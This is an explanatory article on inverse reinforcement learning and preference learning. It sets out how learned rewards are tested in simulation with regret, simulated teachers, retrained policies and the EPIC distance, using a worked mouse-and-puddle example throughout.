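# How rewards learned from behaviour and preferences are validated, and what the standard benchmarks leave untested

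## Two reasons to learn a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent can be a driver, a foraging animal, a robot or a computer program. Its goals are expressed as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and researchers model the agent as trying to maximise the sum of those numbers over time. Preference learning infers the same kind of rule from people's choices between two options.

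Inverse reinforcement learning takes its name from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem and inferred the reward from behaviour. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, estimating people's preferences from sequences of decisions under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields now use very similar mathematics.

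### A board with a puddle

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. For example, the agent might be a mouse on a board of six squares, with a puddle between it and some food.

| empty | empty | empty |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| **start** | **puddle** | **food** |

Each square is a state. The actions are the moves that keep the mouse on the board, so from the start it can go up, or right into the water. The transitions give the probability of each next state after the mouse chooses a move. Every move succeeds on this board, but in many problems the outcome is partly random. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used a test grid where each move had a 30% chance of failing and turning into a random one. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent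 got there.

Now add rewards. Entering the food square is worth 10 and ends the run, entering the puddle costs 4, and every other move counts for nothing. The return is the total reward along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, the straight walk through the puddle has a return of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The detour along the top row takes four moves and has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Here, the mouse goes around the puddle under the optimal policy. If the reward for wading were −1 instead of −4, the straight walk would have a return of 8 and would be optimal.

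### Running the problem backwards

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as finding the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's recorded states and actions, given the decision process without its reward. The demonstrator is the agent being observed, which many papers call the expert. On the board, a researcher films the mouse and has to work out how much it dislikes water.

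If food is worth 10 and the mouse acts optimally, one film of the detour shows that the puddle's penalty is at least 1.71, the value at which the two walks bring equal returns. The film doesn't show how far above 1.71 the penalty is, because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

That calculation relied on an assumption about the mouse. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2023) explains that inferring a reward from a policy requires an assumption about how the two relate, called the behavioural model. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which is the simplest choice but a brittle one. Suppose the mouse walks around the puddle nineteen times and wades through it once. Under strict optimality both routes must be equally good, so the puddle's penalty must be exactly 1.71, even though the mouse avoided it on nineteen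 of twenty walks.

The standard repair is noisily optimal choice, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over every action b available in s

Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows, its probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

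For the mouse at the start, Q is 7.29 for going up and 5 for going right. With β = 1, the probability of going up is exp(7.29) / (exp(7.29) + exp(5)), or about 0.91. The mouse would therefore wade through the water about one time in eleven, so a single wade no longer rules out this reward. The probability of going up falls to 0.76 with β = 0.5 and rises to 0.999 with β = 3.

The same formula goes by several names (Boltzmann rationality, softmax, multinomial logit), and researchers disagree about what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust describe the interpretations. In the economists' version, the agent always takes its best action, but the observer can't see everything it cares about. A particular assumption about how those hidden factors are distributed gives exactly this formula. Much of the IRL literature instead assumes that the agent's objective includes a bonus for spreading its choices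 across actions. An early Bayesian method treats the noise as error. The interpretations can also define Q differently. In the first two, an action's value accounts for the same randomness at later steps, so the probabilities need not match those above. The mouse's wet walk was a mistake if the noise is error, but wading was the best choice that day if the noise reflects something the camera missed, such as the smell of a cat in the top row.

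All of this assumes that the demonstrator's competence is fixed, which is a poor fit for people who are still learning a task. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead model a demonstrator that starts out performing poorly and improves, in one version by gradually approaching the noisily optimal policy described above. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward from such a demonstrator and show that other guarantees are impossible.

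### Asking for comparisons

A more basic limit of demonstrations is that somebody must be able to give one. A person can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot without knowing how to move its joints. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to compare behaviour instead of demonstrating it. A rater watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, declared a tie, or said that the two were not comparable. The researchers fitted a reward function to these answers while training a policy on the current version of that function, and sent new clips of the policy back to the raters.

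Preference learning needs a behavioural model as well, this time linking rewards to choices between options. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) is the total reward in option A. The logistic function turns the difference between the two options' totals into a probability, so only that difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win.

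Suppose a rater who shares the mouse's tastes sees clips of the detour and the wade. Christiano's group add up the rewards within a clip without discounting, so the detour totals 10 and the wade 10 − 4 = 6. The difference of 4 gives a probability of about 0.98 that the rater prefers the detour. The group also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the comparison. This lowers the probability to 0.93.

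When an agent has only two actions, the model of noisily optimal choice uses the same logistic curve as the preference model, applied to β times the difference in Q between the actions. But it is fitted to what an agent did, while the preference model is fitted to which result somebody liked better.

### What the reward is for

Ng and Russell gave two uses for IRL in their abstract. One was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from a demonstrator. The other was to find "the reward function being optimized by a natural system", such as an animal or a person. The mathematics is the same for both, and in much of the literature it is easy to miss which use a paper is meant for.

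Both reasons apply to a self-driving car merging onto a motorway, an example from Arora and Doshi. The car has to merge well itself, and it can learn from recordings of earlier merges how drivers balance safety against speed. It also has to predict whether the driver already in the lane will brake or accelerate, which depends on that driver's own priorities.

Take the skill first. Abbeel and Ng began from the observation that they could drive competently but could not write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, with unknown weights. Their method proceeds in rounds:

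1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outdoes every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Compute the optimal policy for those weights and add it to the list.
3. Stop when no choice of weights leaves the demonstrator ahead by more than a small amount ε.

At that point some mixture of the policies on the list has nearly the same discounted feature counts as the demonstrator, so it earns nearly the same return. On the mouse's board the features would be "in the food square" and "in the puddle", and the detour has discounted counts of 0.729 and 0. Any other policy with those counts earns the same return, whatever food and water are worth. If the counts differ by at most ε and the weights are suitably scaled, the returns also differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng point out that their method may not recover the demonstrator's reward, and that the guarantee does not require it to.

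So the machine succeeds at the first purpose if it collects about as much true reward as the demonstrator did, or as the best possible policy would. Its shortfall from the best policy is its regret. The learned reward is a means to that performance. Arora and Doshi report that engineers using IRL in this way taught a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres after inferring an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight.

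For the second purpose, the learned reward is itself the result. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, used the idea to model how people understand each other. In their model, an observer assumes that others plan roughly rationally given their beliefs, and infers their goals from their actions. Economists want to predict what would happen under conditions that nobody has yet experienced. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high, and has varied so little, that past data alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the market would respond to different taxes.

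Here the model has to be right about a particular agent, such as one mouse or one driver. If the aim is prediction, the model should give high probability to what that agent does on occasions not used for fitting, preferably in a changed environment. If the aim is explanation, it should also recover the reward the agent actually pursues, rather than a different reward that produces the same behaviour. This can't be checked directly for a living mouse, because its true reward is unknown.

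Neither purpose requires a reward. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict actions directly from states, and a machine can act on those predictions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) contrasts learning how an expert solves a task with asking why the expert behaves that way. The usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers to new surroundings better than a policy does. If a wall is added in the middle of the top row, a copied habit of going up leads to a dead end. The rewards of 10 and −4 can still be used to find the best route, which is to wade through for a return of 5.

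Machine learning research has mostly focused on the first purpose. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) distinguish understanding the demonstrator from copying an expert's actions or matching an expert's returns. They write that in most earlier work the inferred reward served mainly as "a mathematical intermediary for mimicking the demonstrator's exhibited behavior". Rawat and Rust likewise find that IRL researchers mostly want to train agents, while economists want to predict the effects of new policies.

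A learned reward can be good enough for guiding a machine but not for predicting behaviour, or the reverse. Suppose the puddle's true penalty for the mouse is 4 and an algorithm infers a penalty of 2. A machine acting optimally on the inferred reward still goes round the puddle and loses no return. But with β = 1, the same reward predicts a 43% chance that the mouse will wade, when the real figure is 9%. Now suppose the mouse wrongly believes the top row is blocked, so it wades every time. A researcher who doesn't know about the false belief will infer that the mouse hardly minds water. On this board, that reward correctly predicts the mouse's usual walk, but a machine acting on it will also wade and get a return of 5 instead of the available 7.29.

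## Simulation tests with a known true reward

Nobody can look up how much a living mouse dislikes water, but a simulated mouse has exactly the reward its programmer chose. Researchers therefore usually test reward learning algorithms on simulated agents. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a true reward, such as 10 for the food and −4 for the puddle.
2. Compute a demonstrator that pursues this reward, and record its behaviour.
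3. Hide the reward, and give the algorithm only the recordings and a model or simulator of the environment.
4. Run the algorithm to obtain a learned reward.
5. Train a policy on the learned reward.
6. Let this policy act, and add up what it earns under the true reward.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call the last two steps the rollout method and trace them to Ng and Russell's original work on IRL.

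### Regret and related scores

The usual score is regret:

Regret = V(π) − V(π̂)

V is the expected return under the true reward, π is the best policy for the true reward, and π̂ is the policy trained on the learned reward. The learned reward affects the score only through the policy it produces. On the mouse's board, the machine goes round the puddle if it infers a penalty above 1.71, for a regret of 0. With any lower penalty it goes through the water, for a regret of 7.29 − 5 = 2.29.

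Papers use several names for nearly the same quantity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) calls this subtraction the "expected value difference". *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes its absolute value and computes it for rewards drawn from a probability distribution instead of for one best guess. Arora and Doshi recommend the "inverse learning error", which compares π̂ with the demonstrator instead of with the best policy.

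The two comparisons agree if the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose instead that the mouse wades on one walk in twenty, so that its average return is 0.95 × 7.29 + 0.05 × 5 = 7.18. A machine that always takes the detour has no regret, and its return is 0.11 higher than the mouse's average. The inverse learning error ignores the sign of this difference, so from the start square it is 0.11, and the improvement counts as error.

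Raw returns also depend on the units of the reward, so many authors rescale them. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review the scores used in human-robot interaction. One is relative reward, V(π̂) / V(π), which is 5 / 7.29 = 0.69 for a machine that wades. Relative regret is 1 minus this ratio. When all returns are negative, researchers have to invert the ratio, and when returns can have either sign, they need another normalisation. One option is to rescale returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

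Two simpler scores can mislead. The first is the difference between the learned reward and the true one, which Arora and Doshi reject because doubling every reward, for instance, changes all the numbers but not the best policy. The second is how often the learned policy and the expert choose the same action, which can be high even when a single wrong action ruins the task.

*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) tested several methods on a simulated sailor who had to reach a goal quickly in changing wind. The true reward put a weight of −100,000 on sailing straight into the wind, and weights between −1 and −4 on everything else. Two of the methods agreed with the expert in 93.91% of states, but one had a return of −11.76, the same as the expert's, while the other had a return of −416.44, mostly because of a few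 moves into the wind. A third result, with 90.90% agreement, had a return of −1,630.48.

### Why matching features is enough

For one family of rewards, a proof can bound the loss before anyone runs a simulation. The family is Abbeel and Ng's weighted sums of known features. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for the true weights. The feature expectations of a policy are its discounted feature counts, averaged over runs:

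μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …]

Since the reward in each state is w · φ(s), the weights come out of the sum, and the expected return is V(π) = w · μ(π). Now let d be the demonstrator's policy, and suppose that the algorithm has found a policy π̂ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, which also keeps the length of w at or below 1. Then:

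|V(π̂) − V(d)| = |w · (μ(π̂) − μ(d))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π̂) − μ(d)‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The bound holds for every w of length at most 1, so it holds for the true weights, whatever they are.

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the detour and the machine wades on one walk in twenty. The discounted counts of food and puddle are (0.729, 0) for the detour and (0.9, 1) for the wade, so the demonstrator's and machine's average counts are about 0.051 apart. The mouse's weights of 10 and −4 have a length of 10.77, so the bound on the loss is 10.77 × 0.051, or about 0.55. The wade earns 2.29 less than the detour, so the real loss is 2.29 / 20, or about 0.11. The bound is loose because it also covers mice with quite different weights.

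This works even if the demonstrator is not optimal, but the features have to cover what the demonstrator cares about. If they do so only approximately, so that the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by a small amount in each state, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference.

### The 128 by 128 grid

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16, each with its own feature. They set each block's reward weight to zero with probability 0.9, and otherwise to a random number between 0 and 1. They then scaled the weights to add up to 1 and discarded grids with fewer than two rewarding blocks. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

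They measured performance as the return of the best policy on the algorithm's list divided by the expert's return, averaged over 20 grids. This is slightly generous, since picking the best policy requires the true reward. For real use, they suggest that a person inspects the policies and picks one, or that the algorithm mixes them.

With only a few demonstrations, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance. A second method, which copied the expert's action in every state the demonstrations covered and otherwise moved at random, needed far more demonstrations to do as well. Two other methods learned one rule of movement for each block and never matched the expert, because one rule per block is too crude to express the best route.

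The result was also much better than the theory promised. Abbeel and Ng prove that it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 64 features, δ at 0.05, and a tolerated loss of 1 on a scale where no return can exceed 100, the formula gives about ten million.

Part of the gap may come from easy grids. Ratia and colleagues found in preliminary tests that placing rewards at random produces problems with little structure, where an algorithm does well once it locates the goal. They built harder ones, such as a narrow passage beside a pit. Even there, all three methods they compared earned more than 0.95 with exact derivatives, against the expert's 0.9964. On the sailing task, the same methods differed by thousands of points. A good score on one simulated task therefore depends heavily on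 how easy the task is.

Abbeel and Ng's other experiment skipped step 1. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated every style recognisably. But nobody had written down a true reward for nasty driving, so they could not report regret and published videos and feature counts instead. In the nasty style, the human spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned driver 32%, and readers have to judge whether that is close.

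### Simulated robots and altered environments

Neural networks later made it possible to run the same test on simulated robots with many joints. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the current policy's, trains the policy to fool the classifier, and derives the learned reward from the classifier's output. To make the expert, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, then hid that reward from AIRL. Most large tasks need an expert trained this way, because nobody can compute an exactly optimal policy for something like a four-legged robot.

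Each algorithm received 50 demonstrations. On a four-legged robot called the ant, a random policy had a return of −108.1 and the expert had 1,537.9. AIRL reached 1,238.6, and GAIL, a related method that copies behaviour without recovering a reward, reached 1,358.7. On a scale where the random policy is 0 and the expert is 1, AIRL scored 0.82 and GAIL 0.89. So a method with no usable reward did at least as well on the standard test as one that had learned a reward. Fu and colleagues concede that such experiments can be seen as "testing on the training set".

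They therefore added tests that change the environment after the reward is learned. In one, they disabled and shrank two of the ant's legs, then trained a new policy on the old learned reward. In another, they moved a wall in a small maze to block the old route to the goal.

The results depended on whether the learned reward could use actions as well as states. A reward that uses actions can simply favour whatever the expert did in each place, so it can fail in new surroundings just as a copied policy does. A reward that depends only on the state, such as "water is bad", still makes sense there. In the altered maze, only the version of AIRL with a reward on states reached the goal consistently. On the disabled ant, its reward was good enough to make the ant crawl, with a return of 130.3, but this was well under half of the 315.5 from training on the true reward. The copied GAIL policy got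 −58.8 and failed to move forward.

A change of environment can also expose an error in a reward that refers only to states. For example, an inferred puddle penalty of 2 causes no regret on the original board when the true penalty is 4. If the detour grows from four moves to six, its return falls to 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90, which is still higher than the true return of 5 from wading. But under the inferred penalty, the return from wading is 7, so the machine wades and incurs a regret of 0.90.

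### Simulated teachers

The rater's true reward is normally unknown in preference learning, so researchers test these methods as they do IRL, in simulations where the true reward is known. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human rater with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, then scored the resulting policy on that reward.

In many simulated tasks a run ends when the robot falls over, and an algorithm can learn from this alone that falling is bad, even when the true reward is hidden. Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings with penalties, so that the algorithm could learn about the goal only from the comparisons.

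On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 answers from the program were enough to train a policy that nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers, the policy trained on the learned reward did slightly better. This is possible because training on the true reward is imperfect, and a learned reward can be easier to learn from. Regret can therefore be negative, and it depends on the training algorithm as well as on the reward.

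The group also ran the tasks with human teachers, which shows how well the simulated teacher substitutes for a real one. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on the ant task. There they were clearly better, apparently because raters were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. On most Atari games, human answers were about as useful as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly less so. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, whereas the simulated curves average three to five runs.

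A teacher who is always right is unrealistic. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated teachers that are irrational in various ways, and proposed scores for both an algorithm's performance and its robustness to these irrationalities. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied the effects of noisy labels in nine Atari games.

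*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) still uses this design. It tests a new method, GenPQR, against an older one, DeepPQR, in a synthetic environment with a known reward. One "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, always has a reward of zero. Fixing one action's reward in each state removes the ambiguity that normally makes it pointless to compare two rewards number by number, so the paper can report the error in the learned reward itself instead of regret.

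| Demonstrations | Anchor action | DeepPQR: squared error, correlation | GenPQR: squared error, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | rare | 2.60, 0.46 | 0.91, 0.66 |
| 1,000 | rare | 1.48, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| 2,500 | common | 0.70, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.73 |

Each figure is an average over 100 runs with different random seeds. The new method's advantage is large when data are scarce but nearly disappears when there is plenty. This pattern would be very hard to establish with human subjects.

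### The circularity objection

The researcher uses a behavioural model to generate the demonstrations in step 2, and the algorithm uses one to interpret them in step 4. Often it is the same model. The test then shows that the algorithm can recover the reward when its behavioural model is correct, but not whether that model describes how people behave.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that asks a designer to choose the best of several candidate reward functions, and infers from the answers what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer's choices are noisily optimal, judged by the behaviour each candidate produces in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues scored the system by its regret in many new environments, which is a stricter test than most. After 20 questions it had often recovered the true reward completely.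 But the simulated designer chose its answers using the same noisily optimal formula that the system used to interpret them.

In the mouse example, the inferred penalty depends heavily on the β that the algorithm assumes. With β = 1 and a penalty of 4, the mouse steps into the water from its starting position about 9% of the time. Given enough data, an algorithm that also assumes β = 1 will infer a penalty of 4. From the same data, it will infer 2.47 if it assumes β = 3, and 6.29 if it assumes β = 0.5. A simulation that uses β = 1 both to generate the behaviour and to infer the penalty would never reveal this error. Regret wouldn't reveal it either, because the machine goes round the puddle under all three penalties.

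This objection applies more to some experiments than others. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the demonstrator's feature counts, not on how the demonstrator chooses, so the behavioural model matters less for copying a skill. Christiano and colleagues had a small mismatch, since their model allowed for random answers but the simulated answers were never wrong, and their trials with people were a real check. B-Pref deliberately introduces a mismatch between the model and the simulated answers.

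Even so, a simulated teacher can only make the mistakes a programmer has thought of. The GenPQR paper points out that if an agent doesn't follow the assumed model, the method still returns a definite reward, but it may not be the agent's actual reward. Finding out which model fits real people or animals requires data from them.

### Scores that disagree with each other

Even when the behavioural model is right, the score can still mislead. Wilde and Alonso-Mora show this for the two kinds of score that roboticists use most. Parameter-based scores compare the learned weights with the true ones. A common one is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Reward-based scores, such as regret and relative reward, compare the rewards of the behaviours that the two sets of weights produce.

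In their smallest example, a robot drives along smooth curves to a goal. The user cares equally about a short path and a gentle one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). One algorithm might infer (0.4, 0.6) and another (0.6, 0.4). Both estimates have an alignment of 0.98, but the first leads to a path worth −5.92 to the user and the second to one worth −6.36, when the best path is worth −5.84. With the goal in a different place, the order reverses. The estimate (0.6, 0.4) gives the best possible path, worth −3.39, and (0.4, 0.6) gives one worth −3.56. Alignment is therefore the same for two estimates that lead to different results, and ranking the estimates by reward on one task gives the wrong order for the other.

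This happens because paths don't change smoothly with weights. A robot planning a route around an obstacle may keep to the left for a wide range of weights, then switch to the right at some threshold. A large error in the weights can therefore be harmless, while a tiny one that crosses the threshold can greatly reduce the reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two worst-case results. The loss in reward can be arbitrarily large for any alignment below 1, however close. A relative reward close to 1 in the training task also does not guarantee a relative reward above 0 in a test task.

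Worst cases may be rare, so they also measured how the scores correlate in three robot problems: the curve-driving robot, a driving simulator and an arm that serves drinks. They drew 100 random sets of weights, used some to represent users, and treated every set as a possible estimate of what each user wanted. Across 1,000 combinations of user and task, the average correlation between alignment and relative reward was 0.41 for the curve-driving robot, 0.45 for the driving simulator and 0.45 for the arm. Individual correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. The average correlations between relative reward in a training task and in a test task were 0.44, 0.48 and 0.80, respectively.

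These numbers probably overstate the problem for a good algorithm. The estimates were random guesses rather than the output of a learning algorithm, and many were far from the truth. The correlations therefore describe the full range of guesses instead of the region near the right answer, where a working method's estimates would be. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that their planning problems are simple and that they did not examine how often published results suffer from these faults. They suggest scoring a learned reward on several test tasks, perhaps chosen to be as difficult for it as possible.

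### Training a fresh agent

Step 5 also involves choosing which policy to score. Many algorithms train a policy while they are still learning the reward, and scoring that policy is convenient. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call it the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips that the teacher compares. They froze the finished reward, trained a new policy (the relearner) on it from scratch, and scored both policies on the true reward.

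McKinney and colleagues' main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A simulated teacher answered 2,000 comparisons, with errors drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. They varied only the sampler's total training time, from one million to eight million time steps. For each setting, they ran the reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each learned reward. Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. Judged by the sampler's performance, as is usual, the longest training gave the best result, although it produced the least useful reward.

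Their suggested explanation is that a sampler that trains for longer soon runs well, so nearly all the clips show good running. The learned reward then contains little information about the clumsy movements every new policy starts with. The sampler never needed that information, because earlier versions of the reward guided it early in training.

In a second experiment, relearners failed for a different reason. The agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms and earned reward for staying in the inner one. Samplers rarely visited the outer room, so the neural network's reward values there were mostly unreliable, and sometimes they were higher than any in the inner room. Some relearners pursued these false rewards and ended up with a true return near zero, while others did better than their samplers. Averaging five networks reduced the falsely high values, and every relearner then did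 at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves performed about the same with one network as with five, so the usual score would not have shown the improvement.

Gleave and colleagues had found a similar split for AIRL, in a maze task like the one Fu and colleagues used. These are true returns, where higher is better:

| Reward used for training | Policy trained alongside the reward | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, altered maze |
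|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True reward | – | −5.99 | −6.05 |
| AIRL, states only | −9.44 | −28.5 | −11.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −6.69 | −6.91 | −28.5 |

The reward on states and actions passes every test in the original maze but fails when the maze changes. The state-only reward looks tolerable if one scores its original policy, but a new policy trained on it fails even in the maze where AIRL learned the reward.

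Gleave and colleagues point out that a fresh policy may do poorly because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to maximise the learned reward, even if that reward is good. The run on the true reward shows that the algorithm can solve this maze, but some rewards are harder to optimise than others even when they favour the same behaviour. This is one reason to measure the distance between two rewards directly, without training a policy.

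It is also unclear how common these failures are. McKinney and colleagues did not see relearners get worse with longer training in a simpler grid, and they note that all their environments and true rewards were simple. But they cite similar failures in Atari games, where Ibarz and colleagues had also frozen a learned reward and retrained on it. These failures matter to anyone who wants to reuse the reward or read it as a description of what the teacher wanted. Someone who only wants a machine that runs well in one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward.

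### The case for simulation

McKinney and colleagues could detect the failures only because they knew the true return of every policy. With human raters, they would not have known whether a relearner performed badly because the reward was wrong, the raters were inconsistent or the task was unclear. Simulation also let them hold the number of comparisons fixed, change one setting and repeat the whole process ten times.

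Simulation also saves human labour. Lee and colleagues call reliance on real human input "prohibitive" for a benchmark that has to evaluate algorithms quickly. Christiano and colleagues tested six variants of their method, with five runs each and 700 simulated answers per run, for a total of 21,000 answers on a single robot task. Their contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so people would have needed between 17 and 29 hours to give that many. One variant, which collected all its comparisons at the start of training, sometimes produced a Pong agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Because the true reward was on record, the researchers could see at once that the learned reward had captured only the defensive half of the game.

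Circular tests, in which the simulated agent obeys the algorithm's own assumptions, are still useful for exposing failures. Success is the least one should expect under these conditions, so failure points to a fault in the method, or to too little data or training. In Ratia and colleagues' sailing task, one established algorithm received 5,120 demonstrations from an optimal sailor and the right six features, but still ended with a return of −15,440, compared with the expert's −11.76.

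## Measuring the distance between a learned reward and the true one

Checking a reward by training a policy is slow and takes a lot of compute. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code and revises them after seeing the results. A typical run trains 40 policies, each for a million simulated steps or more. The returns also measure performance in only one environment. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers place A to B and B to C, and an algorithm that learns the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

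In a simulation, a researcher has access to both the true reward and the learned one and can compare them without training anything, but deciding which differences matter is hard.

### Why subtraction fails

The obvious method is to subtract one reward from the other, move by move, but doubling every reward already defeats it. Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change the numbers but not the best policy. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward with

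R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. On the mouse's board, let the puddle have a potential of 5 and every other square 0. Entering the puddle now earns −4 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 instead of costing 4. Every move out of the puddle costs an extra 5, so the last step to the food earns 5 instead of 10. The straight walk still has a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, and the detour still has 7.29. The mouse collects the puddle's potential on the way in and pays it back on the way out.

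Gleave and colleagues rely on a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Any other term added to a reward can change them, depending on the reward and the environment.

Subtracting one reward from the other can make a reward that produces the right behaviour look further from the true one than a reward that doesn't. The board has twelve possible moves. The shaped reward differs from the true one on five of them, by 4.5 or 5, and the straight-line (L2) distance between the two lists of numbers is 10.7. A reward with a puddle penalty of 1 differs on only two moves, by 3 each, for a distance of 4.2. Yet a machine trained on the shaped reward takes the detour, while a machine trained on the reward that is closer by this measure wades through the puddle. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds the opposite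 case, in which all rewards are tiny, so a reward and its exact negative are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues' solution is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the effects of shaping and scale before measuring the distance between two rewards. The researcher has to choose a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition (a state, an action and the next state) counts in the comparison.

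1. Convert each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

The capitals S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over these draws.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution.
3. Convert ρ to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

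The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

On the mouse's board, the next square determines the action, so the action drops out of the formula. Let the draws cover all six squares equally, including jumps that no mouse could make. Under the true reward, arriving at a random square is worth (10 − 4) / 6 = 1 on average. The canonical value of stepping from the start into the puddle is therefore

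−4 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −5

Under the shaped reward, the average move is worth −3.25 from the puddle, 1.75 from the start and 0.917 over all pairs of squares. The same step then has a canonical value of

0.5 + 0.9 × (−3.25) − 1.75 − 0.9 × 0.917 = −5

The shaping has gone. The table gives the same calculation for several rewards, with uniform coverage of all pairs of squares.

| Reward | Start to puddle: raw, canonical | Puddle to food: raw, canonical | EPIC distance from the true reward |
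|---|---|---|---:|
| True (penalty 4) | −4, −5 | 10, 9 | 0 |
| Doubled | −8, −10 | 20, 18 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0.5, −5 | 5, 9 | 0 |
| Penalty 2 | −2, −3.33 | 10, 8.67 | 0.08 |
| Penalty 1 | −1, −2.5 | 10, 8.5 | 0.13 |
| Negated | 4, 5 | −10, −9 | 1 |

The EPIC distance grows smoothly as the inferred penalty shrinks, although regret on this board jumps from 0 to 2.29 when the penalty falls below 1.71. The distance doesn't reflect the jump because its calculation leaves out which moves are possible. For the same reason, the distance doesn't depend on the board. A penalty of 2 causes no regret here but is too low when the detour takes six moves, and its EPIC distance is above 0.

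The distance depends on the coverage distribution. If the distribution contains only the four moves of the detour, none of which enters the puddle, the reward with a penalty of 1 has a distance of 0 from the true reward.

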